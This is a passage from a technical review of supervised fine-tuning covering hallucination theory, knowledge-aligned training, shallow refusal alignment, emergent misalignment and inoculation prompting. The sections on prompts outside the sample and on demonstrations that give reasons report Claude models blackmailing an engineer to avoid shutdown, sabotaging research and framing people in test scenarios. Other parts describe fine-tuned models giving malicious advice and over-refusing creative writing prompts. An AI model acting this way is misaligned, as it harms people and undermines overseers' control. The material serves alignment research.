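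The result follows from a more general theorem that compares writing answers with judging them. Take an equal mix of valid answers and random errors, and classify each as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. If every training answer is valid, then

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\text{miscalibration}$$

where $V_c$ is the set of valid answers to prompt $c$. If nothing in the data distinguishes a stranger's real birthday from the other dates, the classifier will often be wrong, and so will the answers.

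Minimising cross-entropy keeps the miscalibration term small because scaling down probabilities that are too high would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives the same reason. The miscalibration in the theorem equals the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to such a scaling.

These theorems do not make hallucination inevitable, despite the first paper's title. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it predicts text badly. The singleton bound also gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training data or follow a rule, as in arithmetic.

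### What they say about later training

SFT still minimises cross-entropy, so it favours calibration with respect to the demonstrations. But the singleton bound is too weak to be useful at the size of many SFT datasets. With 13,000 demonstrations, the term in $N$ alone is 0.81. The definition of the singleton rate is more informative because it excludes prompts answered with "I don't know". If demonstrators gave that answer to every rare question, the rate would be zero and the bound would no longer imply any errors. SFT can therefore reduce hallucination without changing the loss, provided someone decides which prompts should be answered with "I don't know".

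Reinforcement learning does not minimise cross-entropy and can make a model less well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They argue that later training can reduce hallucination but worsen calibration in the process.

Kalai and colleagues explain the hallucinations that remain by the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer that is correct with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

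$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. At $t=0.5$, guessing a birthday scores $-0.99$ on average and abstaining scores 0. A reward can include such a deduction. The SFT loss cannot, because it never evaluates the answers that the model writes.

### Fine-tuning on facts the base model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether true but unfamiliar demonstrations cause errors. They used short factual questions and one model, Google's PaLM 2-S. A fact counted as unknown if the base model never gave the correct answer in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, the unknown examples did little harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. With longer training, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for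 every 10% of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training data.

When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, but 61.8% of those answers were correct, compared with 43.0% for ordinary SFT at its best. Over all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

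Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found a similar problem in longer texts. They measured factuality with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. Llama-2 7B's biographies scored 39.1 without retrieval and 55.4 when it could retrieve documents. Yet fine-tuning the model on the more accurate biographies made it slightly less accurate than fine-tuning it on those written without retrieval (35.7 compared with 37.9).

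Their remedy, also called FLAME, keeps human answers for prompts such as requests for stories and replaces the answers to factual prompts with text sampled from the base model, which should contain little that is new to the model. With Llama-2 70B, this raised the biography score from 44.7 to 49.5. The average number of errors per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and the average number of correct facts fell from 21.1 to 19.9. On another set of factual prompts, the score did not improve.

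### Varying the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues call such methods knowledge-aligned SFT, meaning that the claims in the training answers stay within what the base model knows. Their method, Recall Rewrite, checks each claim separately. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, writes five questions about the claim, and the base model answers each of them twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then removes the unknown claims from the response, or replaces the response with a refusal if too little remains. In human-written answers to 3,468 prompts, 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known to Qwen3-4B-Base.

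They varied the share of known claims in the training answers to test whether unknown claims cause hallucination. All versions of the training data had the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in training | Biography FActScore | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
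| 100% | 69.9 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 38.7 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 38.4 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The FActScore exaggerates the improvement because it counts a refusal as fully supported. Excluding refusals, the average would be about 47 for the first model and 37 and 38 for the others, so most of the 31-point gain comes from declining to answer. The first model also made fewer supported claims in total. Compared with the model trained on 50% known claims, it made about 1,600 fewer supported claims, but also about 4,000 fewer unsupported ones.

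The scores barely differ between 0% and 50%, although Gekhman and colleagues' linear relationship would suggest a steady improvement. This may be because a model can learn when to refuse only if the demonstrations are consistent. At 100%, the answers contain only claims the model knows, and refusals replace the answers that depended on claims it doesn't know. At 50%, there are just as many refusals, but most answers probably still include a claim the model doesn't know, so its lack of knowledge no longer predicts whether the demonstrator will refuse. This would fit the forum post's argument that demonstrations have to match the model's knowledge. However, the number of claims per training answer also varied, from 16.5 at 100% to 12.6 at 0%, and the experiment covered only one base model and one dataset.

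A comparison of complete methods shows how much depends on the way developers identify known claims.

| Training answers for Qwen3-4B-Base | Biography FActScore | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Base-model answers, fact-checked | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
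| Human answers without low-confidence claims | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME brought no improvement here. On a second test, which used entities from areas such as finance and computing, it scored 74.4, the same as ordinary SFT. Becker and colleagues point out that a base model's own answers can be false, and training on them may reinforce the errors. Fact-checking the answers before training did help. The original FLAME experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model, which may have produced better training text than a 4-billion-parameter one, so the two results are compatible.

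The row without low-confidence claims comes from an earlier method, UNIT-cut, which removes claims that the base model assigns low probability. This row is the best evidence that knowledge alignment does more than encourage refusals, because the share of supported claims rose by nine points while their number stayed almost the same and refusals did not increase.

Recall Rewrite's refusals were mostly well placed. In the biography test, almost all of them concerned people about whom the ordinary SFT model hallucinated. On a benchmark that mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones about invented concepts, it refused 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% for ordinary SFT. But it also refused more of the answerable ones, and on an instruction-following test it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly for creative writing. TruthfulQA scores barely differed, at 55.5% for Recall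 Rewrite and 54.4% for ordinary SFT. This suggests that repeating misconceptions and guessing unknown facts are largely separate problems, although the test was also multiple-choice, so the models could not refuse.

More demonstrations did not solve the problem. The same base model scored 33.3 on biographies after SFT on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset. Later training stages made a greater difference, as the published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct show.

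| Olmo 3 7B | Biography FActScore | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 34.7 | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Official, after DPO | 66.3 | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Official, after RLVR | 72.4 | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |
| Recall Rewrite only | 56.6 | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |

After DPO, the model refused far more often and still made more supported claims in total, which Recall Rewrite did not achieve with either base model. On the second test, Recall Rewrite scored 82.5 and the final official model 78.4. Knowledge-aligned SFT can therefore match some of the effect of later stages, but nobody has tested whether the gains add together. The method also needs many model calls for every claim in the training data.

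Another approach is to change the loss instead of rewriting the answers. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the demonstrations and adds a loss term, $-\log(1-p)$, on tokens that state poorly supported facts. This is the same loss described earlier for tokens marked as wrong. The labels for these tokens come from a separate analysis of the data.

### Interference with stored facts

Becker and colleagues assume that SFT on unknown facts teaches the model to answer without knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that learning new facts damages similar facts already stored in the network. The paper counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model previously answered the same question correctly.

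In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such decline when it was trained only on known facts.

To find the cause, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the damage came from the model learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should do equal harm. After a million new facts, accuracy on known places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers, although the model had learned the new facts perfectly in both cases. Names between these extremes had intermediate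 effects. The table gives results for 10,000 new facts, along with the similarity between the base model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
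| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simple model of memory explains this pattern. Let $k_j$ and $k_h$ be the network's internal vectors for a new and an old subject, $u_y$ the output vector for an answer $y$, $u_a$ the one for the new fact's answer, and $\bar u$ the average output vector under the model's current prediction. To a first approximation, one training step of size $\eta$ on the new fact changes the old subject's logit for $y$ by

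$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes the model more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the similarity between the two names' vectors. An identifier has only a small effect because its vector is less similar to Milan's.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation, an extra loss term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on known facts then fell by only about 2 points, while the model learned the new facts almost as well. The comparison of names is stronger evidence for interference than this result, which does not by itself favour interference because self-distillation would also limit a newly learned habit of guessing.

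However, that comparison tested only facts the model had learned well. A model that still stores the fact about Milan can answer without guessing, so a habit of guessing might not show on such questions. It would show on questions about people the model never learned about, where there is no stored fact to damage. The biography experiment included many such people, and its refusals rose from 13 to 214 with the same number of refusals in training, which interference does not obviously explain. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) also reports that answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples. Interference and a habit of guessing may therefore account for different errors.

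Some of the earlier evidence fits both explanations. Gekhman and colleagues attributed the decline on new kinds of questions to a learned habit, but similarities between names could also have caused it. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" removes the new facts and the examples of guessing at the same time, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

A better test would be to train one copy of a model on new facts about realistic names and another on the same number of facts about random identifiers, with equal numbers of "I don't know" answers in both training sets. Researchers would then question both copies about places the base model could already describe correctly and about realistic-sounding places absent from its training data. If new facts interfere with old ones, the first copy should make more errors on the familiar places. If training on new facts teaches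 a habit of guessing, both copies should guess more about the unfamiliar places than a third copy trained only on facts the base model could already answer and the same "I don't know" answers. If both predictions hold, self-distillation would protect the facts a model already has, but developers would still need demonstrations matched to what it can answer to teach it when to abstain.

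## Harmlessness: refusals as examples, and behaviour on prompts not demonstrated

A refusal, like "I don't know", enters SFT as the text of a response. The dataset pairs a harmful request with something like "I can't help with that", and training makes those tokens more probable after that prompt. The harmful answer does not appear in the data, so it becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

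### One harmful answer in a thousand

Suppose demonstrators refuse every harmful request, while a fine-tuned model complies with one in 1,000 and refuses the rest with the same mix of wordings as the demonstrators. The model's expected loss is only $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats per request, above the minimum, yet it would give about 1,000 harmful answers over a million such requests.

Small differences in wording can affect the loss far more. In the earlier example, a model that opened with "Yes" and "Certainly" equally often, when demonstrators preferred "Yes" 70% of the time, had an excess loss of 0.082 nats, about 80 times as much. Harmful requests are also usually a small part of a dataset. If they make up 1% of the demonstrations, removing the model's harmful answers lowers the average loss per demonstration by 0.00001 nats. If every refusal opens with the same token, the gradient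 from each refusal pushes that token's logit up with a magnitude of only 0.001.

A risk assessment would multiply the probability of each harm by its severity. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a harm with a severity of 10,000 units adds an average of 10 units per request, and a harm with a severity of 1 unit adds 0.001. The loss is 0.001 nats above its minimum in both cases.

If one demonstration in 1,000 is a harmful answer, perhaps because a filter missed it, the minimiser reproduces that rate, just as it reproduces false answers.

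Held-out loss is therefore a poor way to find rare harms. If the difference between two models' losses varies across demonstrations with a standard deviation of 1 nat, detecting a mean difference of 0.001 nats at two standard errors takes about four million held-out demonstrations. Sampling one answer to each of 3,000 harmful requests would reveal at least one harmful answer with 95% probability, but a person or a classifier would then have to judge them.

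### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the beginning of a response. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base model Llama-2-7B, which complied with 68.6% of them. When they started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model could therefore already continue a refusal, and safety training mostly had to teach it to start one. The safety-trained version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, complied with none of the instructions, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

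Qi and colleagues then measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model at each token of a set of harmful answers. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so if a response gets past its opening without a refusal, the safety-trained model continues much as the base model would. They call this shallow safety alignment.

A sum of token losses can produce this pattern. Suppose a base model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.05, and then predicts each of the next 20 tokens with an excess loss of 0.02 nats. Learning the opening can lower the loss by 3.0 nats, while perfecting the later tokens can lower it by 0.4.

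In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that two Llama base models assign to each successive token of a refusal. It rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They prove that if the later probabilities are close to 1, SFT and DPO both leave the later predictions almost unchanged. The measured probabilities were only around 0.5, which leaves sizeable gradients on single examples. But demonstrators word their refusals differently, so many of those gradients may cancel on average, and the conclusion could still hold approximately.

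Teacher forcing explains this more directly. As Qi and colleagues point out, people do not naturally write responses that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. The demonstrations therefore contain no harmful requests followed by a compliant opening, and the loss has no term for what the model does after one.

Scoring whole responses does not necessarily solve the problem. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that minimises expected harm on the model's own responses. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a response given its first $t$ tokens. Then

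$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[\text{harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb E_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

If the opening already determines whether the response will be harmful, $h_t$ does not depend on the later tokens, so their contribution is zero. In a real model their contribution would be small instead of zero, because softmax always leaves some chance of a late refusal. The chat models in these experiments had generally had preference training as well as SFT, so we cannot tell from the measurements how much of the shallowness comes from SFT.

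Later work found the same pattern in newer models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the divergence from the base model falls from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow.

Several methods extend the effect of refusal training beyond the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues kept the SFT loss and added demonstrations that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. The trained model differed more from the base model at later tokens and better withstood several kinds of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages. On a measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, this scored 9.0, compared with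 3.3 for ordinary DPO. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess the request in writing before it answers. Most of the difference from the base model then appears at the point where the model decides whether to comply, rather than in the opening words.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the new data is harmless. If that data contains no harmful requests, no term in the new loss preserves the model's refusals of them.

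### Prompts outside the sample

The expected loss weights each prompt by its probability under the training distribution, so a prompt with zero probability contributes nothing. Two models that behave identically on every possible training prompt have the same loss, even if one is dangerous on all other prompts. Training still changes behaviour on those other prompts because all prompts share the same parameters, but the direction of the change depends on how the model generalises.

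Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude 4. In fictional scenarios that tested the model as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. The great majority of the harmlessness training data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In the agent scenarios, they suggest, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this account. Most of that safety training was RLHF, so RLHF, like SFT, depends on which prompts it covers.

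### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set. They then asked the models 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

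All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. For instance, after training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the loss of trained refusals cannot be the whole explanation. In mixed datasets, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

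The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between experiments, though it stayed under half in the two described here. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models on 168 prompts from outside the training subject, with eight answers to each. The rate was 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate in Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

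*Position* (2026), a paper critical of research in this area, infers that a harmless shift in the training data is enough to cause some misaligned answers. It trained models on odd but harmless preferences. A judge model rated 5.88% of the coherent answers as misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes, and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on insecure code. Rates of around 5% after training on insecure code are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned malice from it, but the paper's results do not explain rates of 30% or 40%.

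Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas, the kinds of characters whose speech the model learned to predict in pretraining. Making a malicious or careless character more active lowers the training loss quickly because it raises the probability of many bad answers at once, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

A simplified calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a malicious author and 0.999 to a careful one, and the malicious author is 50 times as likely as the careful one to write a typical bad answer. After two independent bad answers, Bayes' rule raises the malicious author's probability to 71%. Gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule, but it can also raise the probability the model assigns to the malicious author.

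Wang and colleagues' evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

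Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account and explain the effect by similarity to the training data. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the later answers was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more harmful answers. Format also mattered, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

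They also looked for a single internal direction that controls misalignment in every model. Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the medical model's rate to 15.28%. When they instead used a system prompt to make a model act evil, distance did not consistently predict how harmful its answers were.

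These results are good evidence against a single evil persona that every harmful dataset activates equally. They are weaker evidence against persona features in general, since a character could be more active on prompts that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different features. The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to an individual prompt, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the network layer that gave the best result.

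A third possibility is that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. However, their search covered only one fine-tuning task, so such a model may exist even if ordinary training rarely produces it.

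When all the training prompts concern medicine, the loss contains no term for questions about money or power, so it does not distinguish a change limited to medicine from a broader one. The problem also occurs in reinforcement learning, where Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by rewarding wrong answers. Further fine-tuning can reverse the effect. After 35 small updates on secure code, the misalignment rate of a model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1%. The same number of updates on correct health advice instead, a different subject, lowered it to 0.5%.

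### The same responses under a different prompt

Inoculation prompting changes how a model generalises without changing the responses it is trained on. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add to each training prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out at test time. The loss on a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes from $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ to $-\log p_\theta(y\mid s,x)$, where $s$ is the added instruction.

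In a simple demonstration, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it applied both habits to other subjects. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English at test time but still often used capitals.

They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, one each of insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular aesthetic preferences. The instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. This is evidence that a model can acquire the narrow behaviour with very little of the broad misalignment, even though ordinary SFT on the same responses produced both.

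The meaning of the instruction affects whether it works. For insecure code, an instruction that described the subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that left them out did not. After the researchers taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A second invented association, between Alice and capital letters, worked less well.

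Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The gradient formula fits this explanation. If a model gives an insecure token a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.6 with it, the size of the gradient on the token's logit falls from 0.95 to 0.4. The instruction also gives the model a condition to associate with the trait. The same reasoning may explain why, in earlier work on insecure code, giving an educational reason for the request reduced emergent misalignment.

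Inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and some system prompts about writing code brought the misalignment back. The experiments covered only SFT.

These results separate the effect of the objective from that of the pretrained model. The objective fits the model to the responses for the prompts in the data, including any added instruction, but does not directly constrain its behaviour when the instruction is absent. That behaviour depends on what the model already associates with the words of the instruction. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, changed those associations directly by training models, before fine-tuning, on synthetic documents about the models' intended values. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

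### Demonstrations that give reasons

If models generalise from narrow harmful examples, they may also generalise from good ones. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 and measuring how often it pursued its goal unethically in three kinds of agent scenario, where it could do so by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Demonstrations | Size (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
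|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines the unethical option | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The demonstrations in the second and third rows all showed acceptable behaviour in situations much like the test, but those with more ethical reasoning worked far better. To produce the responses with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics, then removed the instructions before training. The reasoning is part of the response, so the ordinary loss trains the model to write it. The extra instructions could also have improved the responses in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

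The advice data is stronger evidence of generalisation because only users faced the dilemmas in its conversations, whereas the model itself had to act in the tests. Training on this data matched the results from the larger set of similar scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This depended on the quality of the responses. The misalignment rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's published principles.

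Kutasov and colleagues tested their own company's models on a limited set of tests, and they do not claim that the results rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also found that success on familiar scenarios can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on scenarios like the tests.

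## Other goals through chosen, weighted or labelled demonstrations

Kutasov and colleagues greatly changed Claude's behaviour by changing only the demonstrations. This suggests an objection to the claim that the SFT loss cannot represent which behaviour is better. Any goal that someone can write as a reward defines a best distribution over responses, and SFT can imitate any distribution it has samples from. Given samples from the best distribution, SFT would therefore produce the same model as reinforcement learning. The objection is mathematically correct, and its derivation shows where the information about quality comes in.

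### The reinforcement-learning optimum as a target

Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before training, $r(x,y)$ the reward, and $\beta>0$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from $p_{\text{ref}}$. KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises $\mathbb E_{y\sim p}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$. Define

$$p^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

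Solving this for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(p^\star/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective gives

$$\mathbb E_{p}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^\star)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only at $p=p^\star$, so $p^\star$ is the unique optimum. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for conversations with several attempts at an answer. SFT on samples from $p^\star$ minimises the divergence in the other direction, from $p^\star$ to the model, but the minimiser is the same if the model class contains $p^\star$. Mu and colleagues also prove that the two divergences nearly agree when the model is already close to $p^\star$, even if the model class does not contain it.

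Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| $\beta$ | Factor favouring correct answers, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Correct answers under $p^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.99% |

One way to sample from $p^\star$ is to draw answers from the reference model, keep every correct one, and keep each wrong one with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 14% at $\beta=0.5$. This step requires knowing which answers are correct, but the loss on every kept answer is still the usual $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the grader had rewarded wrong answers by mistake, minimising the same loss would have trained the model to give wrong answers. Data preparation and training together can therefore be used to pursue any goal for which someone has a reward, but the loss only trains the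 model to imitate the kept answers.

### Filtering

The most common way to prepare such data is rejection sampling. A developer uses a model to sample several responses to each prompt, discards those that fail a check, and runs ordinary SFT on the rest. The check can be an answer key, a set of software tests or a reward model with a minimum score. The new model can then write responses for another round. According to *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web agents, only the limited number of rounds keeps the model close to its starting point.

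If the model that is correct 40% of the time generates 1,000 answers, and a checker passes all the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the training data will contain 400 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so 87% of it will be correct. Ideal SFT on this data would give a model that is correct 87% of the time on the same prompts, provided each prompt has the same mix of correct and wrong answers. This model equals $p^\star$ at $\beta=0.43$, where $e^{-1/\beta}$ is 0.1.

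The benefit of a second round depends on the checker's mistakes. If the checker has an independent 10% chance of passing each wrong answer, filtering the new model's answers raises the correct share to 98.5%. If the checker always passes one particular kind of wrong answer and rejects all others, the remaining errors are all of that kind, so further rounds leave the share at 87%.

Averages can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose the model always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. The filtered data is still 87% correct, but every correct answer is for a problem the model could already solve. The only demonstrations for the harder problems are 60 wrong answers, so accuracy on those problems would not improve.

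Developers of agents still rely on filtered SFT. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer by fine-tuning on action sequences that passed verification. Each round adds new sequences to the old ones and restarts from the same base checkpoint to avoid drift. The paper then uses reinforcement learning because filtered SFT plateaus. *Agent Q* reports that filtered SFT tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

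Some filters add no information about quality. Xie and colleagues mention GRAPE, a method that selects responses with a high likelihood under the model. This reduces the mismatch between the data and the model, but a likely response can still be false.

### A lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give a second connection between filtering and reward. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ now be the distribution that produced the responses before filtering. It must give some probability to every response the trained model can write. The model's expected reward is then an average over the reference responses:

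$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}[r]=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,r\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u\ge1+\log u$. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities, with a reward that is never negative, gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[r\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The constant is $\mathbb E_{p_{\text{ref}}}[r(1-\log p_{\text{ref}})]$, which does not depend on $\theta$. If the reward is 1 for responses that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the first term is the average log-probability of the kept responses, multiplied by the share that passed. Minimising the SFT loss on filtered data therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Without the constant, the right-hand side is never positive, so the inequality holds trivially for every model and gives no information about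 how good the model is.

The two sides of the bound are equal when the model matches the reference distribution on every rewarded response, and the gap can grow as the model moves away. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that does so half the time. The reference policy pulls each lever equally often. Two thirds of its rewarded pulls are of the reliable lever, so a model trained on them with SFT pulls that lever two thirds of the time. Its expected reward is 5/6, although always pulling the reliable lever would give 1. The table compares the reward with the bound.

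| Probability of the reliable lever | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (reference) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 (filtered SFT) | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | $-\infty$ |
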